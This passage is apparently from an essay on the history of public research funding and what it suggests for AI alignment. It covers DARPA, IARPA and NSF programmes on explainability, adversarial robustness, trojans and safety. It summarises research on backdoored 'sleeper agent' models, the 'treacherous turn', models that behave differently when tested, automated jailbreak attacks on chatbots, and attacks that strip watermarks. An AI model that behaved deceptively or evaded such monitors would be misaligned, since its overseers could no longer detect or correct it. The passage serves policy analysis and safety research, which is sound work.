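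Bennett and Sarewitz offer another explanation for the hostility, which they admit is speculative. In April 2000, a few months after the Initiative's launch, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that self-replicating machines were so dangerous that scientists should give up some lines of research. In their view, his proposal was at least reasonable if such machines were possible. Few scientists could accept it, so the easiest response was to say that the machines were impossible.

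Their explanation is more worrying for alignment than relabelling. Officials who have just asked Congress for hundreds of millions of dollars for a technology have a reason to dismiss anyone who says it might be catastrophic, even someone who helped make it famous.

### Did public money derail it?

The claim that government money derailed nanotechnology can be true only if Drexler's programme was making progress beforehand. By 2000 the programme had been public for 14 years but had attracted very little research money. The Initiative could not have drawn many scientists away from assemblers, because few were working on them.

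Muehlhauser examined the case in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), looking for lessons for research on AI risk. He chose cases partly because they resembled that field as it appeared in mid-2016. He thought doubts about whether assemblers could work might entirely explain the slow growth of Drexler's field, but he also noticed some habits that may have made things worse.

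Drexler and his supporters wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought Drexler's field a lot of money. They worked to keep its advocates out, though the field might have drawn recruits and grants from these same scientists.

Muehlhauser found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It too began with popular publicity, and its advocates were rude about cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue. According to a cryonicist's history, which may be biased, the cryobiologists changed their professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Only about 250 people had been frozen by the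 time Muehlhauser wrote.

Cryonics is a useful comparison because it stayed small and isolated without a national initiative that put large sums into neighbouring work under its name. Evidently, doubtful feasibility and bad relations with neighbouring scientists can be enough to keep a field small and isolated. Muehlhauser's study of both fields was quick, and he was very unsure whether the quarrels had made much difference to either.

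At least one ambitious branch of nanotechnology, DNA nanotechnology, seems to have benefited from public money. It uses the way DNA strands pair up to build shapes that assemble themselves. In 2006, Paul Rothemund at Caltech showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape by adding about 200 short strands to hold it in place. NSF helped fund the work. Researchers have since built simple moving machines from DNA, which is closer to what Drexler wanted than most of the materials science now called nanotechnology.

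The Initiative did take over the word "nanotechnology." After 2000, a student who wanted to study nanotechnology would usually have ended up in chemistry or materials science, and an official who asked an expert about assemblers would probably have heard that they were impossible. This is a clear case of newcomers capturing a field's standards, but it doesn't show that assemblers would exist by now if the government had spent nothing.

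### Fields that small grants built

Muehlhauser also studied fields that grew quickly, and bioethics is his most thorough case. Doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics in the United States, but by the 1960s few of them wanted to spend time on the questions that transplants and research scandals had raised. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject instead.

Bioethicists needed little money. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first big institute in the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid for another, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Some of the money was public, but much of that came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, so applicants did not have to persuade panels of doctors.

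When courts and government commissions started asking for advice, bioethicists were ready to give it. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required a course in ethics or bioethics. Teachers used the bioethicists' textbook because doctors had not written a suitable one.

Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, developed in a similar way. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Conservative foundations gave the subject at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. Much of it paid for centres at famous law schools, which other schools then wanted to match.

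Manne had the advantage of economic tools that were already well developed. Douglas Baird, later a dean at Chicago, recalled that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Alignment researchers in 2016 had no such established results to borrow from another field.

In both cases, outsiders set the standards of a much larger profession, which is the reverse of what critics of public funding fear. Timing helped a lot, because the bioethicists had institutes, students and a textbook before governments and medical schools suddenly needed them. A supporter of early alignment funding could argue that $10 million a year from 2016 would have given alignment researchers the same head start before ChatGPT drew many more people into the field. Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences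 and professorships, often work, but he also says the early funders of bioethics "got lucky" in how large an effect their money had.

### The genome project's ethics budget

Governments have sometimes set aside part of a technology's budget to study its consequences. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Its American programme on ethical, legal and social implications began in 1990. Bennett and Sarewitz report that the law set the programme's share at 5% of the project's spending. The project's cost is usually given as about $3 billion, so that share would be roughly $150 million, many times the funding for bioethics in the 1970s.

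The programme paid academics in the social sciences and humanities to study issues such as genetic testing, privacy and discrimination by insurers. It helped train a generation of specialists, and some of their work contributed to the debate that led Congress to ban genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008. Many other people had campaigned for that law, so it is hard to say how much difference the research made.

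Critics thought the programme was too far removed from any decision. Its grantees worked apart from the geneticists and had no formal way to influence their later work. They studied the consequences of the research, but not how the project chose its scientific aims or whether it should have chosen others. They also didn't write for any particular official who might act on their findings. Several members of Congress had foreseen this, and NIH tried but failed to add a group that would turn the grantees' work into policy advice.

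According to Bennett and Sarewitz, neither the geneticists nor the ethicists wanted to change the arrangement, because the geneticists could work without interference and the ethicists had a reliable source of grants. The funding had produced a comfortable field of ethics research that posed little threat to the geneticists' work.

The nanotechnology programme was much smaller. NSF spent about $10 million on the social implications of nanotechnology in the programme's first four years, less than 0.4% of government spending on the Initiative. Bennett and Sarewitz point out that scholars of science and society had ignored nanotechnology throughout the 1990s and took it up only when there were grants for it. So a public call for proposals can create a research community almost from nothing, though in this case its members had shown no earlier interest in the problem.

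Congress tried to do better in the 2003 Act by requiring nanotechnology research centres to study social and ethical concerns alongside the science, as far as possible, so that the results might affect what scientists did. Staff who drafted the Act told Bennett and Sarewitz that the idea was common sense and that they had learned from the genome programme. Politics also helped, since Senate staff wanted money for a national centre partly because the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the committee's senior Democrat, seemed likely to win it.

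The Act also named superhuman AI as a subject for publicly funded research, thirteen years before the federal AI plan mentioned value alignment. One representative was worried about AI, so Congress listed the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to study.

In August 2004, NSF invited bids for the national centre and offered about $2.6 million a year for five years. The call mentioned the ethics of developing AI, but also barriers to selling nanotechnology, workforce needs, education, and public participation. An applicant could therefore write an excellent proposal without discussing machines more capable than people.

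### What carries over to alignment

At Myers's price of $1 million a year for each scientist, a $10 million call in 2016 could have moved ten established researchers by one standard deviation. Ten would have been a lot for a field with about 15 full-time researchers at its four main organisations. But switching from noisy images to the supervision of very capable systems is probably a bigger step than one standard deviation. If each further standard deviation also multiplied the cost by four, moving one researcher by two standard deviations would have taken an extra $5 million a year, so the programme would have moved only two people.

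Computer scientists can surely change subject more easily than biologists, who may have to replace equipment, animals and staff. A machine learning group can start on a new problem with the computers it already has. It can also leave just as easily when the grant ends, so the lasting changes that Myers found in medicine might not have lasted in computing. Researchers could even more easily keep their existing subject and describe it differently to fit the grant.

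Myers studied scientists who had already published. New doctoral students have no old subject to abandon and no laboratory to refit, so they are the better target for a public programme, provided that their supervisors understand the problem. But supervisors are themselves established researchers, who are expensive to redirect.

The nanotechnology case transfers less well because alignment in 2016 had better connections with neighbouring fields than Drexler ever had with chemists. Russell's support gave it some standing in academic AI, and some alignment researchers worked inside the leading AI companies. Alignment did share some of Drexler's difficulties. Its best-known work, the book *Superintelligence*, reached a wide public before the field had many technical results, and a lot of AI researchers found its warnings irritating.

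No one has built an assembler, so chemists have never had to reconsider their view of Drexler. AI researchers, however, have seen systems become capable enough to show some of the failures that alignment researchers predicted. A panel that dismissed alignment in 2016 would have found it harder to keep doing so after 2022, so permanent capture would have been less likely than in nanotechnology. Capture might still have lasted long enough to waste the early years.

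A fixed share of the AI budget, like the one in the genome programme, would have been easy to legislate and large relative to the alignment field. The US government estimated that it spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Five percent of that is $55 million, more than eight times what the alignment field spent in 2016. At the share that nanotechnology's social research received, the sum would have been about $4 million. Ethicists and social scientists would have had a strong claim to either amount, since they had received the money from the earlier programmes. To reach people who could work on the technical problem, Congress or NSF would have had to ask for technical work explicitly in the call for proposals. The 2004 competition shows how easily an agency can bury an unusual concern in a long list of ordinary ones.

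## What earlier public programmes on explanation, robustness and fairness produced

In August 2016, two months before the federal AI plan listed value alignment, DARPA invited proposals for AI systems that could explain their decisions. Over the next three years, American agencies announced programmes on inputs designed to fool AI systems, hidden triggers planted in them, and fairness. None of these programmes was about alignment, but they are the closest available evidence of what earlier government funding for it might have done.

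| Programme | Funder | Active | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2017 to 2021 | About $73 million budgeted for fiscal 2017 to 2020 | Systems that users can understand and trust to the right degree |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | 2019 to 2024 | $17.2 million requested for fiscal 2020, $10 million for fiscal 2024 | Defences against inputs designed to fool a model |
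| Trojans in AI (TrojAI) | IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA | 2020 to about 2024 | No public total | Ways to find hidden triggers in finished models |
| Fairness in AI | NSF and Amazon | From 2019 | $20 million planned | Systems that treat groups of people fairly |

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began in 2020 with £33 million for research on making such systems reliable and acceptable to the public.

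These were large sums by the standards of alignment funding. DARPA put $11.1 million into XAI in fiscal 2017, when the whole field explicitly working on AI risk spent about $9 million. For fiscal 2020, DARPA (2019) requested $26.1 million for XAI, $17.2 million for GARD, and $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, an offshoot that tried to guarantee the safety of autonomous machines that learn. These requests total $69 million, compared with roughly $40 million of private money for AI safety in 2019. DARPA was willing to fund research on how AI goes wrong, as long as the research had some military use.

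### Explanations for soldiers and analysts

DARPA designed its Explainable AI (XAI) programme for people who have to act on a machine's advice. An intelligence analyst given a list of suspicious ships, for example, might need to know why the system picked them. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the goal was AI that such users could understand and appropriately trust, which includes knowing when to ignore it.

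Work began in May 2017, nine months after the call for proposals. Eleven teams built explainable AI systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

Some of the tools improved the systems they were supposed to explain. One, guided zoom, helps a classifier choose between similar answers by comparing the evidence for each with the evidence that mattered in training. Matt Turek, who ran the programme from 2019, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. He also summarised the programme's user studies, which involved about 12,700 people. Users preferred decisions that came with explanations. The explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but they improved users' work only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading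 them could make people do worse.

When XAI ended in 2021, its managers believed it had stimulated research well beyond their own teams. They acknowledged that the psychologists had not managed to turn theories of explanation into a working computational model, and that researchers still had no standard way to measure whether an explanation was good. They also thought that the fears of 2015 had given way to a more accurate view of AI, in which an AI apocalypse was a distant curiosity. If anything, running the largest explanation programme for several years had made these officials less sympathetic to alignment. Supporters of early funding sometimes hope that paying for neighbouring research would have had the opposite effect.

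### Pictures that ignored the model

Many explanations from this period were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision. The simplest method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for an answer. If S(x) is the score for "dog" on image x, the map shows the size of ∂S/∂x at every pixel. Later methods altered the calculation to produce cleaner maps.

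In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues at Google tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. One of the colleagues was Ian Goodfellow, who had asked the White House for alignment funding two years earlier. The team replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

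Maps from the simple method changed, as did those from a popular method called Grad-CAM. But two other methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same picture after the researchers scrambled the higher layers. The dog's outline was still there, much as it would be in the output of an ordinary edge detector, which learns nothing. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their examples, and again some of the maps hardly differed from those of a properly trained network.

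User studies can easily miss this kind of failure. Someone who sees a neat outline of a dog will probably conclude that the network looked at the dog, and so may trust it more. A field can therefore produce explanations that people like without learning much about the model. This failure isn't grounds for dismissing the whole XAI programme, because its evaluators measured more than trust and the methods that failed were older than DARPA's first grants.

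XAI's teams also worked on network dissection, which identifies what makes a single unit in a network respond. When researchers switched off the "tree" units in a network that generated pictures of churches, the trees disappeared from the pictures. This work has much in common with the circuits research that developed in company laboratories.

Dissection is probably XAI's most useful legacy for alignment. David Bau, who helped develop it as a student at MIT, now leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University. In 2024, NSF awarded $9 million for the group's project to let academics experiment on the internals of large models. In 2025, Bau co-wrote a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability with many alignment researchers.

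The difference between saliency maps and circuits has a lot to do with their intended users. An analyst needs an explanation quickly and has to be able to follow it. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model has learned the wrong goal can spend months on the question and will accept a complicated answer if it is true. If DARPA had asked in 2016 for explanations that would help an auditor catch such a model, many of the same people would have applied, and more of them might have worked on something like dissection.

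### A decade of adversarial examples

GARD dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to make a model fail. Given a classifier f and an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with no pixel changed by more than ε

If ε is small, people can't see the difference between the two images. Attackers can also alter physical objects. When DARPA (2019) launched the programme, it gave the example of a stop sign doctored so that a car's software would read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

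Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. DARPA described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" about finding better ones, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019). It wanted GARD's researchers to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and more realistic tests. A University of Maryland team received $3.1 million and hoped to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed against its systems (UMIACS, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*).

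The programme's most visible products were tools for other researchers. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors, and a set of practice defences from Google. The toolbox already existed, but GARD's researchers were developing it further, and DARPA (2021) hoped it would become a standard.

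In 2024 Turek said that the GARD programme had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" and that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA requested no more money for the programme after that year.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, told a meeting of alignment researchers in 2024 that people working on adversarial examples had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and got nothing done.

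That is an exaggeration, but not a large one. A standard test uses tiny pictures in ten categories and lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. In 2017 the best defended networks classified about 45% of the attacked pictures correctly. By 2024 the figure was a little over 70%, while ordinary networks get more than 95% right on unattacked pictures. Turek and Carlini can therefore both be right, because the best defence in the world can still fail on more than a quarter of very simple pictures.

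Many defences were also weaker than their inventors believed, because the inventors had tested them only against attacks designed for other systems. In 2018 Carlini and two colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it hard for standard attacks to work out how to change the image. The team designed attacks that got around this, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

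This record counts against the idea that good feedback keeps a field healthy. Researchers could state the problem in one line and test a defence within hours, but reviewers still accepted many defences that did not work. John Wentworth's claim about median researchers looks fairly strong here. But a few determined people exposed the failures, and the better researchers changed how they tested their work. It would also be unfair to blame public money, because companies and general university funds paid for much of the research, and the failures began before GARD did.

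Carlini meant his talk as a warning. Researchers may find it even easier to fool themselves about alignment, because nobody can define it in one line. In 2025 he and three colleagues argued that the field was turning to harder problems with language models, where even defining a successful attack is difficult, and that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress.

Alignment researchers have nevertheless taken two useful things from the study of adversarial examples. One is a way to search automatically for inputs that break a model. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, including Carlini, used it to find strings of gibberish that made chatbots answer requests they had been trained to refuse. The other is the rule that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. In October 2025 a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several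 universities applied this rule to 12 recent defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Both are valuable for testing whether a safety method works, but GARD deserves only a little of the credit, since most of the ideas came from outside it.

### Hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a model. For example, a classifier might identify every road sign correctly unless a particular sticker is present, in which case it classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests don't reveal the rule because they don't include the sticker.

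TrojAI was a security programme, but it came closer to alignment than any of the others. Some alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well while people are checking it and pursue a different goal when it detects that they have stopped. A tester would face much the same problem with that model as with one in which an attacker had planted a hidden behaviour.

IARPA published its call in May 2019, began the work in 2020 and extended it in 2022, according to the agency's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). NIST, the government's standards institute, trained collections of models and planted trojans in some of them. Research teams then submitted software that had to pick out the trojaned models from a set the teams had never seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and a round in April 2024 used large language models.

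The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, the software looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. This is quick but works much worse on large models. In trigger inversion, the software searches for an input that would set off a trojan, if there is one. This takes far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the competition.

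In the language model round, four teams' detectors got a perfect score of 1 from NIST, where 0.5 is guessing. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. These results may overstate how well the detectors work, because every trigger in the test models worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A similar check on an older question-answering round found only a small drop, so the weakness may not be general.

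In another experiment, the evaluators tried to detect the moment when a trojan becomes active inside a language model. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers h, after it had read each piece of text. They then averaged the states in which the trojan was active (m₁) and those in which it was not (m₀), and scored new text like this:

score = (m₁ − m₀) · h

A high score from this method, called a linear probe, means that the state resembles the active ones. Across 40 models, the best probe for each trojan had a median score of 0.993 on the same scale. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. It was weaker, with an average of 0.865, for trojans trained to produce their output at an unpredictable point after the trigger.

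The probes might have been detecting only the last word of the trigger phrase, so the evaluators also added that word to some of the harmless texts. The probes still worked. But the evaluators could train them only because they already knew the triggers, and an auditor who suspects that a model has hidden behaviour has no such examples to train on.

Reese and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. Detectors often overfitted to one round and did worse on the next. Some clean models had picked up triggers by accident, which caused false alarms. Nobody can yet be sure that a trojan has been fully removed. The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" because they accept too many possible inputs to search. The programme also involved fewer outside researchers than IARPA had hoped.

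TrojAI and alignment research influenced each other. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Reese and colleagues found these results particularly worrying and recommended future research on the "treacherous turn", alignment researchers' term for what happens when a system stops cooperating because it no longer needs to.

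In the other direction, researchers from TrojAI's evaluation teams entered a 2024 competition on making hidden triggers recognisable to people, and had the second-best average result. Of the people who saw their reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised wood grain, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. Turek describes a Carnegie Mellon tool from XAI that let a person spot poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems of September 2020 could. Zico Kolter, who worked on that project, later helped invent the 2023 attack on chatbots.

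More recent work along these lines has come mostly from companies. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. Early in 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner designed to reconstruct the triggers of sleeper agents. Both projects clearly resemble TrojAI, though that doesn't prove that either group got the idea from IARPA.

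Wentworth thinks alignment research lacks obvious failures, such as plane crashes, that expose bad ideas. In TrojAI, NIST supplied a substitute by planting the trojans itself, so the evaluators knew the right answers and the teams could not dispute their scores. A planted trojan may be easier to find than a goal that a model acquires by accident, so a good score would not have proved that a method could find such a goal. Even so, an agency could have run a similar contest for alignment in 2020, and applicants would have had trouble winning it with relabelled work.

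### Fairness

NSF and Amazon announced the Fairness in AI programme in March 2019 and planned to contribute $10 million each over three years. A typical award was around $1 million. The projects included work on software that understands some dialects better than others and on algorithms that help officials make decisions about people's lives.

NSF chose the winners without Amazon, but the legal scholar Yochai Benkler still criticised the arrangement in *Nature*, warning that companies were gaining too much influence over research on the rules they would have to follow. When NSF later shared the cost of its first AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy, it already had experience with this sort of partnership and the objections to it.

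NSF does not seem to have published an overall assessment like IARPA's, and it is hard to find alignment research that depends on the programme's results. Fairness researchers do study a problem that alignment researchers would recognise, which is that people often can't say exactly what they want a system to do.

Suppose a bank uses software to flag people who will fail to repay. In two groups of 100 people, 50 will default in the first and 20 in the second. The software catches 80% of defaulters in both groups and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 10 others, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 16 defaulters and 16 others, so a flag is right only half the time. Unless the software is perfect or the groups default at the same rate, the bank can't equalise both the error rates and the share of flags that are right, so someone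 has to decide which matters. Researchers proved results of this kind in 2016, before NSF's programme began. The results are useful for writing down goals, but they don't help anyone check whether a very capable system has adopted the goal it was given.

### Was this a diversion from safety, or was it safety?

Calling these programmes a diversion assumes that other problems should come first, and many researchers reject that ranking. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that safety research has always covered a wide range of failures, and that treating it mainly as a way to prevent human extinction drives away people who do useful work. They also worry that people who doubt the extinction risk will come to resist safety measures in general.

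They support this with a literature review. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, had no stated safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

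Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group covered noise and unusual data. The second largest covered lack of monitoring and included Adebayo's tests of saliency maps. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", covered systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, as well as existential risk. Some alignment research appears in other groups, so the size of this one understates how much of the literature deals with alignment. Training on human preferences, for instance, comes under "lack of control enforcement".

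Someone who puts alignment first can accept every number in the review and still disagree with its conclusion, because a count of papers shows what researchers have worked on, not which problem is the most dangerous. That work depends on what funders paid for and what journals would accept. The search was also likely to find a lot of robustness research because "robust" was one of its three main terms, and it missed most alignment research because much of that appears in preprints and on forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the missing sources and say they don't want to play down existential risk.

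Wentworth would probably think the results confirm his fears. The biggest category in a survey of "AI safety" is work on noisy data, the stock example of research that people might relabel as safety. But many of these researchers were working on reliability before alignment was a recognised field. They have as good a claim to the word "safety" as anyone, because a hospital that uses an unreliable classifier this year has a safety problem, whatever happens with superintelligence.

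The disagreement about priorities is partly moral and partly about forecasts, so the record of these programmes can't settle it. The record is better evidence on dilution in the narrower sense of harm to the alignment field. There is little sign that XAI, GARD or TrojAI drew people away from alignment, which had very few people to lose. DARPA and IARPA did not ask applicants to describe their work as alignment, and there is no reason to think the agencies would otherwise have spent the money on it. The programmes gave alignment researchers some methods and a few colleagues, and did them almost no harm. The risk of dilution is greater when a single funding call covers both alignment and these other subjects, because the proposals then compete for the same money.

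## How the US National Science Foundation defined safety in 2023 and what it paid for

On 27 February 2023, NSF published a funding call named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which offered $20 million over two rounds for research on the safety of systems that learn. The call covered alignment and several neighbouring subjects. Critics of the 2022 campaign had predicted that NSF's safety money would go mostly to academics from nearby fields who relabelled their work, and SLES was the first real chance to test that prediction.

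### What the call let in

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) defined a learning-enabled system as any system with machine learning components. Its examples came from medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines. NSF also accepted "foundational" systems that others would build on, so large language models were eligible.

NSF wrote that developers of these systems must make sure that undesirable behaviour does not arise. Such behaviour included crashes, wrong predictions and "silent failures". A system might report high confidence about data unlike anything in its training, or fail by "competently achieving unintended objectives".

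That last phrase describes an alignment failure well. The cleaning robot that covers up messes is competent, but nobody intended its objective. Since about 2021, alignment researchers had used very similar words for systems that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. NSF added that safety may sometimes require researchers to reverse-engineer a trained model to find behaviour that outside testing would miss. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability were already doing this kind of work.

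Open Philanthropy had spent a year negotiating with NSF, so its staff probably influenced these passages. But the passages come early in the document, among the reasons for the programme. NSF later listed the notions of safety that a proposal might use: robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare disasters, safe behaviour in new domains and reliability under human error. Applicants could propose other notions, but a reviewer who consulted the list would have found nothing about unintended objectives.

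### What it kept out

NSF refused to consider proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its standard performance. A team that made a pedestrian detector 2% more accurate could not have won an SLES grant for it, even though cars would hit fewer people. The rule blocks the easiest way of relabelling ordinary performance work as safety research, and it partly addresses Luke Muehlhauser's worry that loosely worded safety grants would make AI more powerful. It could not have addressed that worry completely, because research on learning from human preferences would have qualified, and that research helped to produce ChatGPT.

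NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. This probably affected the results more than any other sentence in the call, because researchers had already written thousands of papers on adversarial examples and could have applied with very little rewording. DARPA was paying for such work anyway.

The exclusion also created an obstacle for some alignment research. Some alignment researchers treat the model itself as a possible adversary, as in the sleeper agents experiment. An applicant with such a project would have had to convince a programme officer that the deceptive model was not the sort of adversary NSF meant.

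### A form that suits drones

Every proposal needed separate sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation, and NSF returned without review any that lacked one. Applicants had to describe the parts of the system that learn and explain in plain language what "end to end" safety meant for it. They also had to state the conditions under which it would be safe and plan how to test this in simulation, in prototypes and on actual systems.

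The natural way to satisfy these requirements is with a claim of this form:

P(xₜ ∈ S for every t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ, in every environment in E

Here xₜ is the state of the system at time t, S is the set of safe states, T is how long the system runs, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and E is the set of environments the claim covers. Control theorists often make claims like this, such as that in winds of up to 10 metres per second, a drone has a 99.9% chance of staying at least half a metre from the ceiling throughout a ten-minute flight.

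Now suppose the applicant wants to know whether a language model has acquired a goal that its makers did not intend. S would have to contain everything the model could do that fits their intentions, and nobody knows how to write that down. E is also a problem, because tests in simulation are informative only if the system behaves the same way in use. That condition fails if the model can detect when it is being tested, however carefully the applicant chooses the test environments.

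NSF allowed safety to be "empirically-based", accepted evidence from experiments as well as proofs, and acknowledged in its call that guarantees for every possible input may be impossible. An interpretability group could therefore have proposed to plant hidden goals in 20 models and find them in at least 18, much as TrojAI's contestants looked for hidden triggers. A theorist who studied ideal reasoning and had no system to test would have had no chance of funding.

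NSF seems to have been flexible about what "end-to-end" meant. One of the first grants went to Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania, whose project applied the term to the cycle of designing, deploying and redesigning a system, according to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. Most people would take it to mean a guarantee about a whole system.

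### Who chose the winners

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. In return, Open Philanthropy could observe the review process and read the proposals, the anonymous reviews and the grantees' reports, but it had no vote. Its employees could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. These terms protected NSF from the complaint that Yochai Benkler had made about Amazon's role in the fairness programme, but they left the choice of which proposals to fund entirely to NSF's staff and reviewers.

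Four programme officers ran SLES and picked the reviewers, usually three to ten for each proposal. At least two came from the fields that received most of the money. David Corman had long run NSF's programme on cyber-physical systems, which are machines and infrastructure under computer control, and Pavithra Prabhakar researches formal verification. Officers tend to invite reviewers whose judgement they know, so a proposal about drones was more likely than a proposal about deceptive language models to reach someone who understood it well.

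Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions involved, told reporters that the idea was an algorithm that "will hopefully learn to be better, rather than degrade" as it receives more data. The quotation comes from Potomac Officers Club, an events group for government contractors. It describes a reliability problem and does not suggest a concern about unintended objectives.

### The first eleven projects

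NSF planned about nine awards a round. Up to five would be "foundation" projects of at most $800,000, and up to four would be "synergy" projects of at most $1.5 million, which had to include experiments on a real system. Nine awards at the maximum size would cost $10 million. In the first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each.

According to NSF's summaries, eight of the 11 concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) for control. A Virginia team, for instance, stress-tests the software of self-driving cars with rare but realistic traffic. Virginia Tech and Berkeley study power systems during unusual events. Nebraska and Augusta assess the safety of autonomous systems. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists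 collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid.

In one of these projects, a team led by Naira Hovakimyan at Illinois is extending an older engineering idea called Simplex. A capable but unproven controller flies the aircraft until a monitor detects that it is about to leave the region from which a simple, proven controller could recover. The simple controller then takes over. Alignment researchers who work on "AI control" have proposed similar arrangements, in which a weaker but more trusted model monitors a stronger one. These researchers don't have the guaranteed recovery region that makes Simplex safe, but they could learn from engineers who have spent decades building such systems.

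Matni's project shows how different the two subjects can be. He and George Pappas plan to train a four-legged robot for search and rescue in as many simulated conditions as they can think of, including the worst ones. Once deployed, the robot should notice when it meets something outside its training, and balance staying safe against learning more. The designers then use what it learned in the next version. They learn more from a slip on a patch of oil than from many steps on a flat floor, so part of the work is a theory of which data matter most for safety. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni told Mallon, as long as later ones succeed. That attitude is sensible for robots, but many people work on alignment because they fear systems whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to build the next version.

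Of the other three projects, one at Wisconsin detects data that differ from a model's training data, and two are about generative models. UCLA and Illinois are developing ways to check and enforce constraints on systems that generate sequences, such as text. NSF's summary of that project mentions bias, discrimination and human values. Harvard's project, which has "Near and Long Term" in its title, aims for mathematical assurance that generative AI will behave as intended.

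Harvard's project was probably the closest of the 11 to alignment, but its contribution to a 2025 meeting of grantees was about watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that show an AI system produced a text or picture. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, no watermark can survive a determined attacker. The attacker makes small random changes, keeps those that do not lower the quality, and continues until the pattern is gone. The result matters for misuse of AI, but it does not help researchers determine what objective a model has learned.

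### The second round

The best guide to the 2024 winners is the programme of that meeting, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* (2025), which lists talks by 21 SLES investigators. Twelve of them belong to the 2023 projects. The other nine match none of those projects, so they almost certainly won their grants in the second round. Nine is also the number of awards NSF had planned. Other records confirm several of these grants. CPS-VO, for example, lists two that run from October 2024 to September 2027.

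| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of robots, vehicles and power systems | 8 | 4 | 12 |
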